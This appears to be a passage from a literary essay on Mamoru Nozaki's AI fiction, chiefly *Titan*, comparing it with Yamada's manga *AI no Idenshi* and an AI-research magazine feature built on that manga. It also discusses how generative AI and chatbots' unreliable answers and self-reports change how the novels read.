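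Suter's essay doesn't discuss Nozaki, but two of the novels it covers are relevant to his subject. Keiko, in Sayaka Murata's *Convenience Store Woman*, has chosen to work as a shop clerk for eighteen years and finds fulfilment in the shop's precise routines. The narrator of Kikuko Tsumura's *There's No Such Thing as an Easy Job* leaves her old job with burnout and asks an agency for work that needs almost no thought. Suter remarks that the tasks she gets are the kind that AI would do best. Coeus resembles both women because he is worn out by work but still wants it to mean something. Although neither novel has robots in it, both may be closer to *Titan* in their treatment of work than much robot fiction is. They also suggest that Michielsen is right to connect *Titan* with the role of companies and careers in Japanese life.

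### The manga that AI researchers borrowed

The closest parallel to *Titan* is Kyuri Yamada's manga *AI no Idenshi* (AIの遺電子), which ran in the boys' magazine *Shōnen Champion* from 2015 to 2017. It follows a doctor who treats humanoids, artificial people with minds of their own. The title replaces a character in the Japanese word for "gene" with the one meaning "electricity". Keyaki (2019), in a review also titled *AI の遺電子* for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, describes a world in which humanoids have the same rights as humans, and their abilities are limited so that they don't necessarily outperform humans. Industrial robots have no rights and do everything from manual labour to comforting the unhappy. A "super-advanced AI", run at the level of the state, ranks above everyone and created the humanoids for reasons the manga doesn't explain.

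Keyaki, then a researcher at Denso IT Laboratory, cites a scene where the doctor explains that people rely on this AI because they have experienced its results, even though they don't understand it. Keyaki contrasts this arrangement, which seems to work, with Osamu Tezuka's *Phoenix*, where people obey the electronic brains that govern them until civilisation is lost. Keyaki adds that following decisions nobody understands is rather like ancient rulers governing by the cracks in a tortoise shell.

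Yamada thus gives three kinds of machine the work and traits that Nozaki combines in Coeus, which labours like the industrial robots, suffers like the humanoids and helps to govern like the super-advanced AI. In the manga, people can be kind to a humanoid patient without disturbing the machines that keep society running. Seika's patient is itself one of the machines her society relies on, so she can't keep the two apart. Yamada's arrangement is tidier and much more practical, since a machine that runs something as essential as the water supply should probably not have a childhood. The drawback is that nobody in Yamada's world can ask the governing AI how it is, or expect to understand the answer.

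The society's magazine returned to the manga in January 2020 with a special feature. Its editors, Fukuchi, Osawa and Miyamoto (2020), wrote in *『AI の遺電子』に学ぶ未来構想術* ("Learning from *AI no Idenshi* How to Imagine the Future") that they wanted to hear what researchers dream about, since researchers can usually make only sober, realistic predictions in public. They were more interested in how Yamada builds a plot than in his forecasts. An episode starts when a patient brings the clinic a problem, which is a conflict that was bound to arise once the technology had spread. To resolve it, Yamada has to understand both sides. In one episode, a humanoid who wants to be a traditional comic storyteller asks to feel hunger in order to mime eating noodles more convincingly. In another, a scholar agonises over leaving research to AI.

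The editors asked thirteen researchers to apply this method to their own fields. Yamada first wrote a guide to it, which he later turned into a short manga for the issue. Each researcher then imagined their theory or technology in general use, an incident it might cause, and how people would resolve it. They could submit an outline or a finished short story. Afterwards they met Yamada to discuss one another's pieces, and they could revise their own before publication. The feature had support from a state-funded project on how SF has influenced AI, led by Hirotaka Osawa at the University of Tsukuba. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's record, the project ran from 2018 to 2021 and involved studying past fiction and writing new fiction about how AI might enter society.

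This form of reception is rather demanding, because the researchers had to use the work, not just admire it. No AI researcher is known to have used Nozaki's fiction in the same way. *Titan* came out three months too late for the feature, though *Know* and *Hello World* were already out. It is unconfirmed whether he appears in *AIを生んだ100のSF* ("The 100 SF Works That Gave Birth to AI"), a later book on the subject.

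The form of Nozaki's novels may be part of the reason. Yamada's self-contained episodes each have one technology, one conflict and one settlement, a template that a busy engineer can fill in. Nozaki's plots depend on a reversal that changes what the story was about, which is hard to teach and not much use for thinking through a product's side effects. Still, *Know* seems to have offered good material, since its brain implants and information ranks raise the kind of two-sided dispute the editors wanted.

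### Nozaki's fiction after ChatGPT

No Japanese article has turned up that reinterprets *Know* or *Titan* in light of generative AI, though it offers a new way to read both. In *Know*, access to information is scarce. Chatbots now give almost everybody fluent answers, but the ability to tell which are true is scarce. Noriko Arai, who led a project to build an AI that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam, makes a similar point in Works. When she asked ChatGPT about a folk song, it confidently gave a wrong title, and when she corrected it, it apologised and invented another. She guesses that fewer than five per cent of people can use such tools and reliably catch the errors.

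Seika's counselling in *Titan* assumes that once Coeus can talk, what he says about himself is evidence of how he is. A reader could easily accept that in 2020, but anyone who has since asked a chatbot to describe its sadness knows that a machine can produce a moving account on request, whether or not it feels sad. Coeus's early slowdown is therefore more important evidence now than when the book came out, because that symptom doesn't depend on what he says.

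Other Japanese novelists have talked openly about AI and their own writing. Qudan caused a stir by saying that she had written about five per cent of *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* with AI. The Decoder's *Award-winning author wrote "about 5 percent" of her book using ChatGPT* reports her view that it helped her fulfil her potential. Suter considers the admission less alarming than it sounds, because Qudan used a real chatbot for the heroine's long exchanges with a fictional one.

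Keiichirō Hirano told Works that he still resists using AI for his fiction. He thinks it is good at reworking what was once popular but bad at surprising people or moving them over the length of a novel. He also believes readers want a bond with somebody living through the same times. In his novel *Honshin* (2021), a young man has his dead mother recreated as a virtual figure with her voice and smile. She comforts him at first, but she can only repeat the past, and he gradually loses interest. He can leave her without wronging anyone because she is only a likeness, whereas the recorded people in Nozaki's *Hello World* have lives of their own, so erasing them would be a crime.

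In November 2024 Nozaki published the novel *Shōsetsu* (小説, "novel"). He is not known to have discussed AI and writing in any interview about it. The book was shortlisted for the 2025 Japan Booksellers' Award, for which shop staff choose the title they most want to recommend. In the final round, 441 booksellers from 336 shops read all the nominated books and voted for three, giving their reasons, according to the Japan Booksellers' Award's *2025 HonyaTaisho* (2025). Akiko Abe's *Cafuné* won. Nozaki's nominations had come mostly from SF readers and writers, but the shortlisting meant that several hundred people who sell all kinds of books read his novel.
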